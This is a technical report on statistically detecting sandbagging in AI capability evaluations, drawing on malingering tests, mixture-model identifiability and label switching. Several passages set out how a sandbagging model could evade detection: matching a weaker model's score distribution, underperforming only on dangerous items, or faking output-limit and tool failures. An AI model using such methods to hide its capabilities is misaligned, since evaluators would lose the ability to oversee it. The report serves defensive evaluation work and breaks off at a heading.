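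People who scored just below perfect were more likely to be feigning than the manual's cut-off would indicate. A score of 48 passes under the manual's rule, but the model puts the probability of feigning at 0.91. The likelihood ratio behind this figure is very uncertain (95 per cent interval 6.8 to 740) because only 33 people had that score. The manual's cut-off caught only about a third of the estimated feigners. The researchers then used both trials and flagged the 250 people whose probability of feigning was above 0.80. They calculated that about 241 of them were feigning, which is two thirds of all feigners, and that the other nine came from the 839 honest people.

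These numbers come from the same model that produced the classifications, so nobody could check them against the truth. The choice of model also matters. Two models with smoother curves converged poorly and sometimes gave results the researchers considered implausible, such as a share of feigners below 20 per cent.

Mossman and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. Latent-class methods choose the classes that minimise error, so their accuracy estimates are upper limits. These methods can also make a test seem valid when it is only reliable. For example, counting the letters in a person's surname gives the same answer every time, so it can look like an accurate test of malingering.

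### How far this carries over to AI evaluations

The biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI evaluations is that they depend on honest test-takers scoring near the maximum, which language models often don't. Designers of memory tests for malingering make them easy enough for people with real impairments to pass. In Ortega and colleagues' second experiment, the stroke patients averaged 97 per cent, which made the coached students' 64 per cent highly suspicious. A language model that scores 64 per cent on a test of dangerous capabilities may be performing at its full ability.

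A person with an independent 97 per cent chance of success on each of 45 items would score 37 or lower about once in 20,000 attempts. With an 80 per cent chance, they would score that low about 70 per cent of the time. A score that indicates feigning on the easy test would therefore be normal on a slightly harder one.

Adding questions that any capable model should answer correctly would help an evaluator detect a model that underperforms on everything, as a person who feigns general memory loss might. But a model that sandbags only on dangerous material would answer these questions honestly, much as some claimants seem to pass the TOMM while feigning on other tests.

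The perfect results also come from very few people. Ortega and colleagues had 22 honest participants across both experiments, excluding the two students who ignored their instructions. With no false alarms among 22 people, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For the 12 stroke patients alone, the limit is about 22 per cent. An evaluator who screens hundreds of honest runs needs a much lower limit.

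Real feigners also seem harder to catch than instructed ones. A cut-off of 90 per cent correct would have caught every feigner in Ortega and colleagues' experiments, whereas the TOMM manual's 90 per cent cut-off caught only about a third of the estimated feigners in the forensic sample. The comparison is rough because the tests and populations differ and the second figure is an estimate. Still, a detector that works in experiments where researchers instruct or train an AI model to sandbag may do worse on a model that sandbags without such instruction or training.

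The problem in the surname example could also arise in AI evaluations. If a faulty code interpreter lowered scores on several programming benchmarks, a latent-class model could find a clear low-scoring class and estimate that the benchmarks detect it very accurately, even though no AI was sandbagging. Several benchmarks of the same type could also dominate the analysis, as the two TOMM trials did. Agreement between tests is better evidence of sandbagging when they don't share tools, prompts or question formats.

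A language model without memory of earlier runs starts afresh each time, so its runs are easier to compare than those of a person, who learns from the first trial of the TOMM and may behave differently in the second. The studies of people offer little guidance on using repeated runs, because neither Ortega and colleagues nor Mossman and colleagues tested a statistical model in which the same person feigns on one occasion and tries honestly on the next.

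## What scores alone can and cannot identify

In the studies of feigned memory loss, honest people scored near the maximum, which left little doubt about the honest success rate. An evaluator of language models usually has to estimate p, q and π from the scores, and quite different values can predict exactly the same scores. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions* (Blischke, 1962) points out that the parameters of a mixture can be estimated only if the mixture is identifiable.

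### One, two and three items per run

Suppose each run consists of a single item, which the model passes or fails. However many runs the evaluator collects, the results determine only the overall success rate, (1 − π)p + πq. A rate of 0.64 fits both π = 0.1, p = 0.7, q = 0.1 and π = 0.4, p = 0.8, q = 0.4, so the capability could be 70 per cent with sandbagging in one run in ten, or 80 per cent with sandbagging in four in ten. *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) shows the same problem more generally for one item and two classes of equal size, where raising one success rate and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the distribution of results.

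With two items per run, the evaluator can also see how often both answers in a run are correct, which depends on how much the success rate differs between runs. This still isn't enough to identify π, p and q. For example, rare but severe sandbagging (π = 0.1, p = 0.70, q = 0.10) and common but milder sandbagging (π = 0.5, p = 0.82, q = 0.46) both predict two correct answers in 44.2 per cent of runs, one in 39.6 per cent and none in 16.2 per cent.

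A third item separates them. The last column of the table shows a population with no sandbagging at all, which becomes important below.

| Correct out of 3 | Rare, severe sandbagging | Common, milder sandbagging | No sandbagging, varying rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.9% | 32.4% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 35.3% | 36.0% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 24.1% | 23.4% |
| 0 | 9.7% | 8.2% | 8.4% |

In general, identifying the K classes of a binomial mixture requires at least 2K − 1 items per run, so two classes require three. Teicher noted in the 1960s that binomial mixtures are not identifiable in general and gave results for finite ones. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) credits a 1964 paper by Blischke with showing that the 2K − 1 condition is necessary and sufficient. This result assumes that the classes have different success rates and that none is empty.

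*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains why scores from fewer than 2K − 1 items can't identify a mixture of K binomials. The mixture has K success rates and K − 1 free mixing weights, which makes 2K − 1 unknowns. A test with n items has n + 1 possible scores, but their probabilities must add up to one, so they give only n independent equations. With two items and two classes, there are two equations for three unknowns.

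The same work shows how this affects a Bayesian analysis, using two simulated datasets of 500 trials each, both with true success rates of about 0.27 and 0.82. One dataset has 250 observations of two trials each, and the other has 100 observations of five trials each. The posterior concentrated around the true rates with five trials per observation, but with two it spread along a long ridge of values that fit equally well. More observations would have narrowed the ridge without shrinking it to a point, so the prior can influence which part of the ridge receives the most probability.

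The three items must also share the same draw of z. If each run has its own indicator, three one-item runs cannot replace one three-item run. If a model has one indicator for all its runs, the items from all those runs count toward the three, but the model supplies only one draw of z. Estimating π, the share of models that sandbag, then requires many models, no matter how often each one repeats the test.

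The binomial model also treats all items as equally difficult. An evaluator can relax this assumption by recording which items the tested model answered correctly, not just how many. Three items have eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. A two-class model with separate success rates for each item has seven unknowns: six rates and π. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses a theorem by Kruskal to show that three observed variables identify such a model for nearly all parameter values, provided the answers are independent within each class.

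### How much data a small difference needs

Identifiability assumes unlimited data, but the differences in the table are small, so detecting them can take many runs. To decide between the rare and common versions of sandbagging with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, an evaluator would need about 9,700 runs if they compared only the share with three correct answers. Using all four possible scores reduces this to about 570, because the versions differ more in how often they produce one or two correct answers.

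This comparison allows only two candidates. If the evaluator must estimate all three parameters, getting a 95 per cent interval for π of plus or minus ten percentage points takes about 670 runs when sandbagging is rare and severe. It takes about 9,500 runs when sandbagging is common and milder, because p and q are closer together.

Adding items to each run is much more efficient here. With 20 items, rare but severe sandbagging would produce a score of 4 or lower in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 0.8 per cent for common but milder sandbagging. A few dozen runs would usually be enough to tell the two apart, but this calculation assumes fixed success rates within each class.

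### When success rates vary within a class

Drawing each run's success rate from a Beta distribution adds a parameter for how much the rates vary. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* analyzes this model for two classes that share the parameter. Each text to be classified corresponds to a run, and the repeated judgments of that text correspond to the run's items.

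Four items don't always identify the model, even though it has only four unknowns. In the study's example, written in this report's notation, π = 0.50, p = 0.90 and q = 0.15, with a correlation of 0.50 between items in the same run. With four items, the score probabilities are exactly the same for π = 0.75, p = 0.95, q = 0.38 and a correlation of 0.71 (rounded values). Five items distinguish these two sets of values and identify the model for almost all parameter values. Giving each class its own amount of variation adds a fifth unknown, so at least five items are then necessary, but counting unknowns doesn't show that five are enough.

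Scores on n items determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates. The first moment is the average rate, the second also reflects how spread out the rates are, and the third also reflects how skewed they are. Any two distributions with the same first n moments imply the same distribution of scores, even if one has two classes and the other is continuous.

The last column of the table, for example, comes from a single honest class whose success rates follow a Beta(3.91, 2.20) distribution. With two items per run, this population is indistinguishable from either sandbagging population. With three, telling it apart from the common but milder sandbagging would take about 28,000 runs at the same 5 per cent risk of error. According to *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021), identifiability may fail when the number of different success rates is unlimited.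 An evaluator who allows honest ability to follow any distribution therefore cannot rely on the three-item rule.

Strong correlation can make interval estimates unreliable even when the model is formally identifiable. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* includes a simulation with 250 texts, ten judgments each, and success rates of 0.90 and 0.15. The beta-binomial model's nominal 95 per cent intervals for the gap p − q contained the true value 95 per cent of the time when the correlation was 0.25, 88 per cent when it was 0.50, and 56 per cent when it was 0.75. The simpler binomial model's intervals contained the true value only 59 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.25 and almost never at 0.50. More judgments per text hardly reduced its error when the correlation was high.

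Answers to different questions in one evaluation are probably less correlated than repeated judgments of one text, so these figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary benchmarks. They are more relevant to agent tasks in which one early mistake affects everything after it. If all the items in a run succeed or fail together, the run provides no more information than a single item, and the two classes cannot be identified however many items there are.

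### When the classes overlap

A mixture can also satisfy every formal condition and still be useless because its classes are too close together. Feller, Greif and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in *Principal stratification in the Twilight Zone*, using about the easiest case possible. They mixed two normal distributions with the same known spread and known shares, so they had to estimate only the two averages.

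With 200 observations and class averages half a standard deviation apart, the estimate was about equally likely to be roughly right, to show no difference between the classes, or to put the higher class below the lower one. Even with 2,000 observations and averages three quarters of a standard deviation apart, the chance of a correct result was only 70 per cent. Feller and colleagues found similar problems in Bayesian estimates with common default priors.

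Requiring q to be lower than p rules out the reversed order, but the two classes can still collapse into one. The cause of the reversals also remains. The estimated order of the classes depended on the skewness of the data, meaning whether the longer tail is on the low or high side, and skewness is hard to measure precisely. In the sandbagging model, where π is unknown, skewness helps show which class is the minority, so a noisy estimate of it could make a sandbagging minority look like a majority.

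On a 20-item test with fixed rates of 0.70 and 0.40, the class averages are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the problem is mild. If sandbagging lowers the rate only from 0.70 to 0.65, the distance is about half a standard deviation. The distance also shrinks when rates vary within each class. With the Beta(7, 3) and Beta(4, 6) distributions used earlier, the averages are about 1.7 standard deviations apart on 20 items and at most about 2.1 apart however long the test is.

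Real data show the same dependence on the gap. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* compared its model's classifications with human labels in 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset. On the accuracy measure that Mossman and colleagues used, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the average was 0.96 when the two classes' success rates were more than 0.8 apart, but 0.70 in the five combinations with a gap between 0.2 and 0.5. Success rates of 0.70 and 0.40 differ by 0.30, which is in that lower range. Classification of evaluation runs could be more accurate if their items are less correlated, but having enough items for identification does not ensure that it will work well.

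### A model that sandbags in every run

So far, some runs have been honest, so the scores have contained at least some information about p. If a model sandbags in every run, π for that model is 1 and the term with p disappears from the likelihood:

P(k) = Bin(k | n, q)

Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of the items right over thousands of runs, and the evaluator already knows that all of them are sandbagging. Every value of the model's capability p above its sandbagging accuracy q then fits the scores equally well. If the prior treats all combinations with p above q as equally probable, the posterior for capability is flat from 40 to 100 per cent, with an average of 70. Another thousand runs would make the estimate of 40 per cent more precise but barely change the range of possible capabilities.

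A stronger assumption about sandbagging narrows the range of possible capabilities, but the assumption must come from outside the scores. If the log-odds shift δ in Ortega and colleagues' model is 1.25, a success rate of 40 per cent when sandbagging implies a capability of 70 per cent. If δ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3, the implied capability ranges from 52 to 93 per cent. It is impossible to tell which δ is right from the evaluated model's runs.

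Scores may identify a model's relative strengths even when they cannot identify its overall level of capability. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates an AI system's abilities along several dimensions from its results on tasks. If each system has its own free baseline, its overall level cannot be identified, but the pattern of strengths and weaknesses around that level can be. By the same logic, if a model lowered all its abilities by an equal amount on the scale of the statistical model, its scores would still show which abilities are strongest, although safety thresholds usually concern the overall level.

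### A weaker model or a sandbagging one

In practice the evaluator doesn't know whether the runs are sandbagged. A model that always scores around 40 per cent could be a sandbagger with q = 0.40 or an honest model with p = 0.40, and both give the same distribution of scores.

Comparing scores across several models doesn't separate sandbagging from low ability either. Suppose eight models score around 70 per cent and two score around 40, each over 100 runs. A mixture with one class indicator per model and common success rates within each class would sort them into two groups with near certainty and estimate that about 20 per cent are sandbagging. But the two low scorers may simply be smaller models. The near certainty is only about which group each model belongs to, and calling the low-scoring group "sandbagging" assumes that all ten models are equally capable.

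Allowing honest models to differ in ability makes the mixture model more realistic but its classifications less certain. In the earlier Beta example, the limit of 6.75 on the likelihood ratio is the ratio between two assumed densities at 0.40, one for sandbagging rates and one for honest rates. A single model's scores can determine that its rate is 0.40, but not what either density is.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) extends the problem from scores to all observable behaviour. It describes an evaluator and a model by the inputs each can tell apart. A model that can draw every distinction the evaluator can, and perhaps more, can ignore the extra distinctions and answer as a less discerning model would. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart must answer both the same way, so an evaluator who can tell them apart and tests both can expose the limitation. Tests can therefore show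 that a model can make at least certain distinctions, but not that it can make no others.

An evaluator who relies on behaviour alone therefore cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. Mahran concludes that a safety case must assume the model's cooperation if behaviour is its only evidence that the model lacks an ability. The theory is idealised, since it assumes that the same input always gets the same reply (counting any random seed as part of the input) and that the model can compute whatever replies the imitation needs. It also concerns the ability to distinguish inputs, which is necessary for success at a task but doesn't guarantee it. Real imitations may contain mistakes that a more discerning evaluator could notice.

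A sandbagger can evade the two-class binomial much more easily than Mahran's ideal evaluator, because the binomial uses only the number of correct answers. The sandbagger only needs to match a weaker model's distribution of scores, not its wording or particular mistakes. Closer imitation is also feasible. Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging models trained on a weaker model's outputs defeated detection methods that relied only on behaviour.

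### Runs known to be honest

The most direct solution is to include runs that the evaluator knows to be honest. These runs determine p, which leaves only q and π to estimate. In the two-item example, the average rate is 0.64 and the probability of two correct answers is 0.442. If honest runs show that p is 0.70, then

p + q = (p² − 0.442) / (p − 0.64) = 0.048 / 0.06 = 0.80

so q is 0.10 and π is 0.06 / 0.60, or 0.10. If they show that p is 0.82, the same calculation gives q = 0.46 and π = 0.50. Two items per run are now enough.

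This calculation assumes that sandbagging runs follow a binomial distribution. *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (2012) considers what remains identifiable if one distribution is known and the other can have any shape. Some sandbagging runs might then pass as honest ones, so the scores determine only a minimum for the share of sandbagging. If the true distributions are binomial, this minimum is

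π × [1 − (q / p)ⁿ]

With π = 0.10, p = 0.70 and q = 0.40, the minimum share of sandbagging runs is 0.043 for one item, 0.081 for three and almost 0.10 for twenty. If q is 0.65, the minimum is only 0.077 even with twenty items. Knowing the honest distribution therefore gives a useful lower limit on how common sandbagging is, especially when sandbagging is severe and the test is long.

The known-honest runs must have the same success rate as the honest runs hidden among the uncertain ones. That requires the same model or an equally capable one, with the same tools, prompt format and item difficulty. The detection team in the exercise by Taylor and colleagues had a weaker reference model known to be benign, but they could use it to measure only its own honest rate. In a model organism, researchers can switch off the sandbagging with a password and measure p directly, but nobody has such a password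 for a model that has learned to sandbag by itself.

Labels for both classes can improve the estimated share of each class without improving the ranking of individual texts. In the three combinations with a gap of about 0.16, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* revealed the correct labels for 5 per cent of the texts. The average error in the estimated share of positive texts fell from 29 percentage points to 3, but the model's ranking of the remaining texts got worse because a few labels couldn't reliably show which class had the higher rate. Even when the share is correct, an individual text is hard to classify if its judgments are almost as probable under one class as under the other.

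The improvement came partly because the labelled texts had nearly the same proportions of the two classes as the full sample. The theory behind the method requires that a text's true class doesn't affect its chance of being labelled. An evaluator who can confirm some honest runs but no sandbagging ones violates this condition, so the share of honest runs among the labelled ones is not a valid estimate of 1 − π.

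### The same model under different incentives

An evaluator can also give the same model the same questions with and without a reason to underperform, so that differences in ability between models don't affect the comparison. Haroen and colleagues did this with Kimi K2.6. Their plain condition omitted a note about dangerous capabilities, which included a warning that models scoring above a ceiling would have the capability removed.

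If the model is honest in the plain condition, those runs determine p, the success rate on honest runs. Suppose a model succeeds 70 per cent of the time without the note and 64 per cent with it. The six-point drop could mean that the model sandbags on 10 per cent of the runs with the note and succeeds on 10 per cent of those, or that it sandbags on 20 per cent and succeeds on 40 per cent of those. The evaluator can distinguish these possibilities if each run has at least two items that share the same z.

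The design needs the model to try honestly in at least one condition, and the evaluator must know which one. A model that sandbags equally in both conditions will show no difference, just as an honest one would. The model must also notice the incentive and believe it. Haroen and colleagues' system prompt told Kimi to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability evaluations, which gave it an unusually clear reason to react. A model with an unknown goal may react to something the evaluator hasn't thought to vary.

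Changing the condition must not affect honest performance either. A long warning might distract a model or make it more cautious. An evaluator can check this by adding an equally long note that gives no incentive to underperform. Even then, a score gap doesn't establish that the model underperformed strategically. OpenAI compared safety and capabilities framings for GPT-6 Astra and found a shortfall that ethical doubts could largely explain.

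### Capability predicted from other evidence

When nobody has seen a model's honest runs, its expected score can be estimated from other benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23 per cent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two underlying factors explained more than 90 per cent of the variation among models on shared benchmarks. The researchers used this pattern to predict scores they had hidden, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

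They also tested the method on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release and five scores from the new model. The median error was 4.83 points. A model that scores 40 per cent where the method predicts 70 would therefore deserve investigation, but a score of 65 would not be unusual. Because half the errors are larger than the median, an evaluator should use the method's 90 per cent prediction intervals.

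This comparison assumes the model was honest on the benchmarks used for the prediction. If it sandbagged on everything, the predicted score would also be too low. The comparison also assumes that the tested ability normally rises and falls with the others. A developer who removes dangerous biology from the training data may produce a model that is strong in general but honestly weak in that area. The scores Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected are mostly for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and general knowledge, so their error figures may not apply to tests of dangerous capabilities. Their sources also used different settings, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software alone can shift a score by more than five points.

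Training compute can be used to predict a model's score without using the model's answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier work that found benchmark performance moderately predictable from training compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a curve to the results of models trained with less compute and used it to predict the result of the one trained with the most. For the models and benchmark it tested, the forecasts were useful if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Without them, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

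An evaluator who uses compute in this way has to know how much the developer used and assume that the new model gains capability from compute at the same rate as the models trained with less. Different training data or additional training after the main phase could change that rate. The evaluator also has to assume that the earlier models were honest, because a curve fitted to sandbagged scores would predict another low score, and a sandbagged result from the new model would then look normal.

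## Label switching and the naming of classes

The two-class model requires q to be lower than p. Without that condition, the scores may determine both success rates and still leave open which rate belongs to the sandbagging class. Suppose one evaluator sets the honest rate at 0.70, the sandbagging rate at 0.40 and π at 0.10. Another evaluator swaps the names, with an honest rate of 0.40, a sandbagging rate of 0.70 and π at 0.90. For a run with k correct answers, their likelihoods are

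0.90 × Bin(k | n, 0.70) + 0.10 × Bin(k | n, 0.40)

0.10 × Bin(k | n, 0.40) + 0.90 × Bin(k | n, 0.70)

Exchanging p with q and replacing π with 1 − π only reorders the two terms, so it never changes the likelihood, whatever the scores are.

A prior can favour one naming. But if p and q have the same prior, and the prior for π is symmetric around one half, the swap leaves the posterior unchanged too. The posterior then has two mirror-image peaks, or modes. With three classes, there would be six possible namings and at least six modes.

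### What happens to the averages

Bayesian software usually describes a posterior by drawing thousands of sets of parameter values, with more probable values drawn more often. The program is called a sampler, and one sequence of its draws is a chain. Label switching happens when some draws use one naming of the classes and some use the other. In the table below, half the draws use each naming, and the class probability is for a 20-item test.

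| Quantity | First naming | Swapped naming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honest" success rate | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| "Sandbagging" success rate | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| π | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Class probability of a run that scores 8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Overall success rate | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Higher of the two success rates | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first four averages are useless. Every run would get a class probability of 0.50, whether it scored 2 or 20. Stan's *Label switching in mixture models* points out that the average for the mixing weight is one half whatever the data are. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, show the same effect on measurements of 1,000 crabs that Karl Pearson analysed in 1894 as a possible mixture of two subspecies. The crabs' class probabilities were all close to one half,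 although the draws clearly contained two groups.

Some summaries stay the same when the class names are swapped, including the last two rows of the table, the predicted distribution of future scores, and the probability that two runs belong to the same class. For runs that score 8 and 10, that probability is about 0.36. An evaluator could use these pairwise probabilities to sort runs into groups, but they would not show which group is sandbagging.

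### Why one chain can hide the problem

In a case study for Stan, Michael Betancourt simulated 1,000 measurements from two groups centred at −2.75 and 2.75, each with a standard deviation of 1. He gave both groups the same priors and ran four chains. Three chains settled on one naming of the groups and the fourth on the other, and none of them switched. The combined averages for the two centres were −1.33 and 1.47, which match neither group. R-hat, a statistic that compares chains and should be close to 1, was above 50. None of the four chains would have shown a problem if examined alone.

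A chain that never switches gives usable averages, and Stan's *Problematic Posteriors* lists running only one chain among its "Hacks as fixes". But a sampler that can't reach the mirror image may also be unable to reach a different explanation of the data. Jasra and colleagues ran a Gibbs sampler, which alternates between drawing the hidden labels and drawing the parameters, on 100 simulated points from four groups. After 150,000 iterations it had found the four group averages but visited only one of the 24 equivalent modes. They therefore treat visiting every naming as a minimum test of whether a sampler has explored the posterior. Other statisticians, whom they quote, consider those visits redundant. The visits are redundant if the posterior has only two mirror-image modes, because the second adds no information, but an evaluator doesn't know in advance that there are no other modes.

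### Summing out the indicator

The Gibbs sampler has difficulty switching between namings partly because it draws z for every run. To reach the other naming, it would have to change nearly all the labels, and changing a few at a time passes through combinations that fit the scores badly. With the summed likelihood from the two-class model, there is no need to draw the labels. Fifty runs have about 10¹⁵ possible sets of labels, but the summed likelihood has only two terms per run.

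The probability of a long run can be too small for a computer to store, so Stan's log_sum_exp function adds two probabilities on the log scale. After sampling, the evaluator calculates each run's class probability in every draw and averages over the draws. This gives more precise estimates than drawing the class label z and counting how often it equals 1.

Summing out z does not remove label switching. Betancourt's four chains used the summed likelihood and still split between the two namings.

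### Ordering, priors and relabelling

The simplest remedy is to allow only values with q below p. When Betancourt ordered the two centres, all four chains agreed, with the centres estimated at −2.73 and 2.87 and the lower group's share at 0.62, close to the true 0.60. His Stan case study also proves that, if the original priors were symmetric, this restriction doesn't change any summary that doesn't depend on the class names. An evaluator can get the same result by sampling without the restriction and then swapping the class labels in any draw where q exceeds p. For example, a draw with p = 0.41, q = 0.69 and π = 0.88 becomes p = 0.69, q = 0.41 and π = 0.12. If the rates vary within each class, the evaluator orders the class means and swaps the precisions along with them.

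Jasra and colleagues call such a constraint artificial when it is imposed only for convenience. The constraint is better justified here, because sandbagging lowers a score by definition.

Informative priors are a second remedy because they can make one naming more probable than the other, but they are less reliable than they seem. Betancourt gave the two centres strong priors at 4 and −4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 measurements all four chains reached the favoured naming, but with 1,000 one chain got stuck in the wrong one. He attributes this to the probability remaining in the wrong mode, but in his printed output the log density there is about 180 lower, which makes that mode roughly 10⁷⁸ times less probable. The chain was trapped, and treating its draws as a real possibility would have been a mistake.

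A prior on π alone can also give a class the wrong name. Suppose p and q have identical priors, with no ordering, and the evaluator gives π a Beta(1, 9) prior because they expect sandbagging to be rare. If 80 per cent of the runs are in fact sandbagging, the prior density is still about 65,000 times higher at π = 0.20 than at π = 0.80. The high-scoring minority would then be labelled "sandbagging".

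The third remedy, relabelling, lets the sampler switch labels freely and renames the classes afterwards. *Dealing with label switching in mixture models* (Stephens, 2000) argues that artificial constraints fail in general and proposes relabelling algorithms instead. The version that Jasra and colleagues describe starts with a provisional table of class probabilities for all runs. For each draw, it calculates the class probabilities under each naming and keeps the naming whose probabilities are closer to the table. The average over the renamed draws becomes the new table, and the procedure repeats until no names change. It can stop at a local optimum, so it needs several starting points. The R package *label.switching* (Papastamoulis, 2015) implements relabelling methods.

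On the crab data, relabelling put the two averages in a consistent order and pushed most class probabilities away from one half. Relabelling makes the class names consistent across draws, but someone still has to decide which class to call sandbagging. For a model with two classes and one success rate in each, ordering the classes by success rate keeps the names consistent and settles which class is sandbagging, with less work, as long as the classes are well separated.

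### When ordering exaggerates the gap

Sorting the two rates in each draw always assigns the larger one to p, even when it is larger only by chance. Suppose each rate is estimated at 60 per cent, give or take 5 points, with independent errors. The larger values then average 62.8 per cent and the smaller ones 57.2, so sorting creates a gap of 5.6 points between two classes with the same estimate.

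Jasra and colleagues found a distortion of this kind when they fitted six groups to the velocities of 82 galaxies, in thousands of kilometres per second. When they forced the group averages into ascending order, the lowest was estimated at 8.07 and the highest at 34.84. Relabelling gave 9.71 and 32.92. In every draw, the constraint had assigned the most extreme values to the outermost groups, regardless of which group they came from.

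An empty class causes a worse problem. If all the runs are honest and succeed 70 per cent of the time, the model can fit them with p = 0.70 and π = 0. The runs then provide no information about q, so q follows its prior below 0.70. Under a uniform prior, q averages 0.35, and an evaluator who looks only at the two rates sees a 35-point gap even though no run was sandbagged. The scores fit equally well with π = 1, q = 0.70 and an empty honest class, in which case capability, p, would average 0.85 under a uniform prior.

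Constraining the order of p and q also hides how uncertain that order is. As Stan's documentation warns, an analyst who counts the draws with the opposite order will always find none, because the constraint excludes them. The analyst learns more by reporting the whole posterior distribution of p − q, checking how much of it lies close to zero, and seeing whether a one-class model fits about as well.

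None of the remedies can separate classes that overlap heavily in the data. Betancourt repeated his simulation with group centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. Even with 1,000 measurements, the 95 per cent interval for the mixing weight ran from 0.20 to 0.82, almost the same as under the prior, and ordering did not make the posterior easier to explore. Jasra and colleagues had similar trouble with the heights of 454 plants of two types. Relabelling removed the switching, but the model put 80 per cent of the plants in one group, whereas an earlier analysis had estimated 57 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Jasra and colleagues had added small random amounts to the rounded heights.

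### A low-scoring class

Even a well-separated lower class is only a set of runs with low scores. The statistical model does not represent intentions, and the evaluator chooses to call that class "sandbagging". The name is justified only if other causes of low scores are rare or the model accounts for them separately.

An honest run with a 70 per cent success rate that hits its output limit after 12 of 20 questions gets 8.4 answers right on average. That is 42 per cent of the full test, close to the 40 per cent assumed for sandbagging. The probability of scoring exactly 8 is 23 per cent in such a run and 18 per cent in a sandbagging one. A two-class model gives a score of 8 a sandbagging probability of 0.84, whichever kind of run produced it.

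A tool that crashes halfway through a set of programming tasks has much the same effect, as does a safety refusal that the scoring program counts as a wrong answer. Refusals are harder to interpret than crashes because the model chooses not to answer. But an evaluator can see from an open refusal that the score understates what the model might do, whereas sandbagging is meant to look like inability.

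### A third class for failed runs

The evaluator can add a class for runs that failed for technical reasons. If such runs always score zero, Stan's user guide offers a ready pattern in the zero-inflated model, which adds extra probability to a result of zero. Let φ be the share of failed runs and π the share of sandbagging among the rest:

P(k) = φ × I(k = 0) + (1 − φ) × [(1 − π) × Bin(k | n, p) + π × Bin(k | n, q)]

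Here I(k = 0) equals 1 for a score of zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose φ is 0.05, π is 0.10, and the success rates are again 0.70 and 0.40. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 fail and 95 are sandbagging. A two-class model that combined these would estimate the sandbagging share at 14.5 per cent and its success rate at 26 per cent. In the three-class model, a zero on a 20-item test is almost certainly a failed run, because a sandbagging run would score zero only about once in 27,000 runs.

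That works because this sandbagger never aims for a score of zero. If it answered every question wrongly, all 145 runs would score zero, and no amount of data of this kind could separate the failures from the sandbagging. With the extra class, the model could then classify sandbagging runs as technical failures, especially if the prior treats such failures as common.

The model needs a third class, with its own success rate, for failures that leave some answers correct. With three binomial classes, each run must have at least five items instead of three, and there are six ways to name the classes instead of two. The evaluator can't name them by ordering their success rates, because a truncated run may score higher or lower than a sandbagging one. In the example above, the two averages are 42 and 40 per cent, so the truncated and sandbagging classes would overlap too much for the scores alone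 to separate them well.

### Screening the transcripts first

The evaluator can often identify a technical failure from the transcript rather than the score, because an error message or a missing final answer shows it before anyone fits a model. The evaluator can then fix the fault and repeat the run, or score only the items the model reached. Scored this way, the truncated run has 8 correct answers out of 12, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 46.6 to 0.18 and the class probability from 0.84 to 0.02. This correction assumes that the cut-off was not deliberate and that the missing questions were no harder than the others.

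Screening takes time and can bias the results. If reviewers read only the low-scoring transcripts, they will remove unlucky honest runs but keep the lucky ones, which raises the estimate of capability. They should apply the same rules to every run, preferably without seeing the score. Even then, difficult tasks may crash the tools more often than easy ones, so removing the crashed runs may leave an easier test than the original.

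A sandbagging model could also produce the signs used to screen out runs, by writing until it reaches the output limit or by giving its tools commands that fail. Dropping those runs would discard the evidence, so it is safer to keep them in a separate category, report how many there are, and check whether they become more frequent when the model has a reason to underperform. The choice of screen can decide the result, as it did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, where the shortfall nearly vanished only under the broadest screen.

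## The prior on how common sandbagging is

Even after an evaluator has screened out broken runs and named the classes correctly, the probability that a run with a given score is sandbagging can vary widely with the mixing weight π. In the 20-item example, a score of 10 has a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in favor of sandbagging. The probability is then 0.04 if one run in a hundred is sandbagging, 0.30 if one in ten is, and 0.79 if half are.

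| Score out of 20 | Likelihood ratio | π = 0.01 | π = 0.10 | π = 0.50 | Break-even π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 46.6 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 570 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The break-even value, 1 / (1 + LR), is the π at which the two classes are equally probable. An evaluator who publishes it lets readers apply their own prior. For a score of 8 it is 2.1 per cent, so a reader who thinks sandbagging is more common than that should consider the run more likely to be sandbagged than honest. Moving π from 0.01 to 0.50 multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 99, about as much as three or four fewer correct answers would.

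### Three priors compared

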